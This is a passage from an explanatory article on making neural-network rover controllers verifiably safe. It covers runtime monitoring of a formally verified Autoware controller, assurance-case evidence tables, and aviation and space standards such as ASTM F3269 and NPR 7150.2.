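These results show that the guarantee depends heavily on its model. On the fast course, the best controller failed the model check two thirds of the time, so the proof didn't cover most of that drive, though nothing went wrong. A rover is much slower, which should help, but it slips far more than a car on a road. The guarantee also assumes perfect sensing, so engineers would have to add sensor error to the tolerance.

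*Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* (Ishii, October 2026) applied a slightly modified version of this model to Autoware, an open-source system for self-driving vehicles. Ishii had to redo the proofs because they relied on features that newer versions of KeYmaera X no longer offer. Rover missions could face the same problem, since they can last well over a decade.

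Ishii checked recordings of simulated drives, divided into short stretches that each ended at a waypoint. The table gives the share of stretches in which the vehicle satisfied every condition of the model and reached its waypoint, with a speed tolerance of 0.8 m/s:

| Position tolerance | Simple simulator | More detailed simulator |
|---|---|---|
| 5 cm | 63.9% | 43.7% |
| 20 cm | 83.9% | 77.3% |
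| 80 cm | 84.9% | 80.7% |

The vehicle reached its waypoint in every stretch that satisfied all the conditions, as the proof predicts. A 5 cm tolerance excluded many more stretches than larger tolerances did, especially in the more detailed simulator, but increasing it from 20 to 80 cm made little difference. Engineers could use the same method to find a realistic tolerance for a rover, then check whether the gaps between rocks leave that much room. However, Ishii's monitor only analysed the drives afterwards and never intervened.

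### Building an assurance case

An assurance case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It starts with a main claim, divides it into smaller claims and supports each with evidence. Rowanhill and colleagues present theirs as a tree, with the evidence at the ends of the branches. Their main claim is that the network and filter together are safe even when the network gives an unsafe command.

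The table gives some of the evidence they require for a correct filter. The last column suggests equivalents for a rover.

| Claim | Evidence for the aircraft | Possible evidence for a rover |
|---|---|---|
| The safety limit is correct | Specification, peer review, official sign-off | Review of the tilt calculation, including lifted wheels |
| The vehicle model is good enough | Analysis and more detailed simulation | Braking tests on rock and on several kinds of sand |
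| The model covers the disturbances | Table of limits, literature and expert review | Lowest friction and highest slip assumed for each terrain |
| Control rates and delays are known | Documentation | Longest measured delay from sensor reading to braking |
| The mathematics is correct | Derivation and expert review | Proof checked by computer |

Only the last claim is purely mathematical, so a better proof can't make up for weak evidence about the soil. Even if each of the five claims independently has a 99% chance of being true, the chance that all five are true is only about 95%.

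An assurance case is useful because engineers must write down why they believe each assumption, so other people can challenge the weakest one. But a detailed diagram can make a poor argument look convincing, so a rover team should keep updating the case during the mission. For example, each alarm from the plant monitor is evidence against the model, and engineers should investigate it even if the rover stopped safely.

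### Which standards apply to a rover

Most of the relevant standards are for aircraft. One of them, ASTM F3269, defines an architecture for run-time assurance. He et al. based their design on the 2021 version, placing a monitor, a switch and one or more backup components around the neural network. This architecture is very close to the safety partition described here, so a rover team could adopt much of it.

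Rowanhill and colleagues examined two sections of MIL-HDBK-516C, the US military's airworthiness criteria. They found only two criteria there that a complex network would have difficulty meeting and that an argument about the filter could address. One requires engineers to evaluate whether software contributes to hazards. The argument only partly satisfies this criterion, because it covers only the hazards that the filter's limits prevent. The other concerns the plan for verifying all the system's functions, and they identify no such limitation for it. The result is encouraging, but it is an analysis of how to comply and does not certify an aircraft.

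The aviation bodies SAE and EUROCAE have jointly drafted a standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for developing machine-learning components. It would help engineers document how they trained and tested a network, which a safety partition doesn't do. For spacecraft, the European standards organisation ECSS, of which ESA is a member, has a machine-learning handbook that gives guidance rather than binding requirements.

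None of the aircraft standards automatically applies to an uncrewed rover on Mars, but a mission can choose to follow ASTM F3269 or use the military criteria as a checklist. NASA's software engineering requirements, NPR 7150.2, do apply to its rovers, and other agencies have their own rules.

Hobbs and colleagues define certification as determining whether a system meets criteria for a class of similar systems. Rovers hardly form such a class, because there have been so few and their designs differ so much. Each mission team will therefore have to decide how much evidence is enough. Because a rover carries no people, the team can reasonably accept a higher risk of failure than an airline could, but it should accept less risk if the rover works near astronauts.
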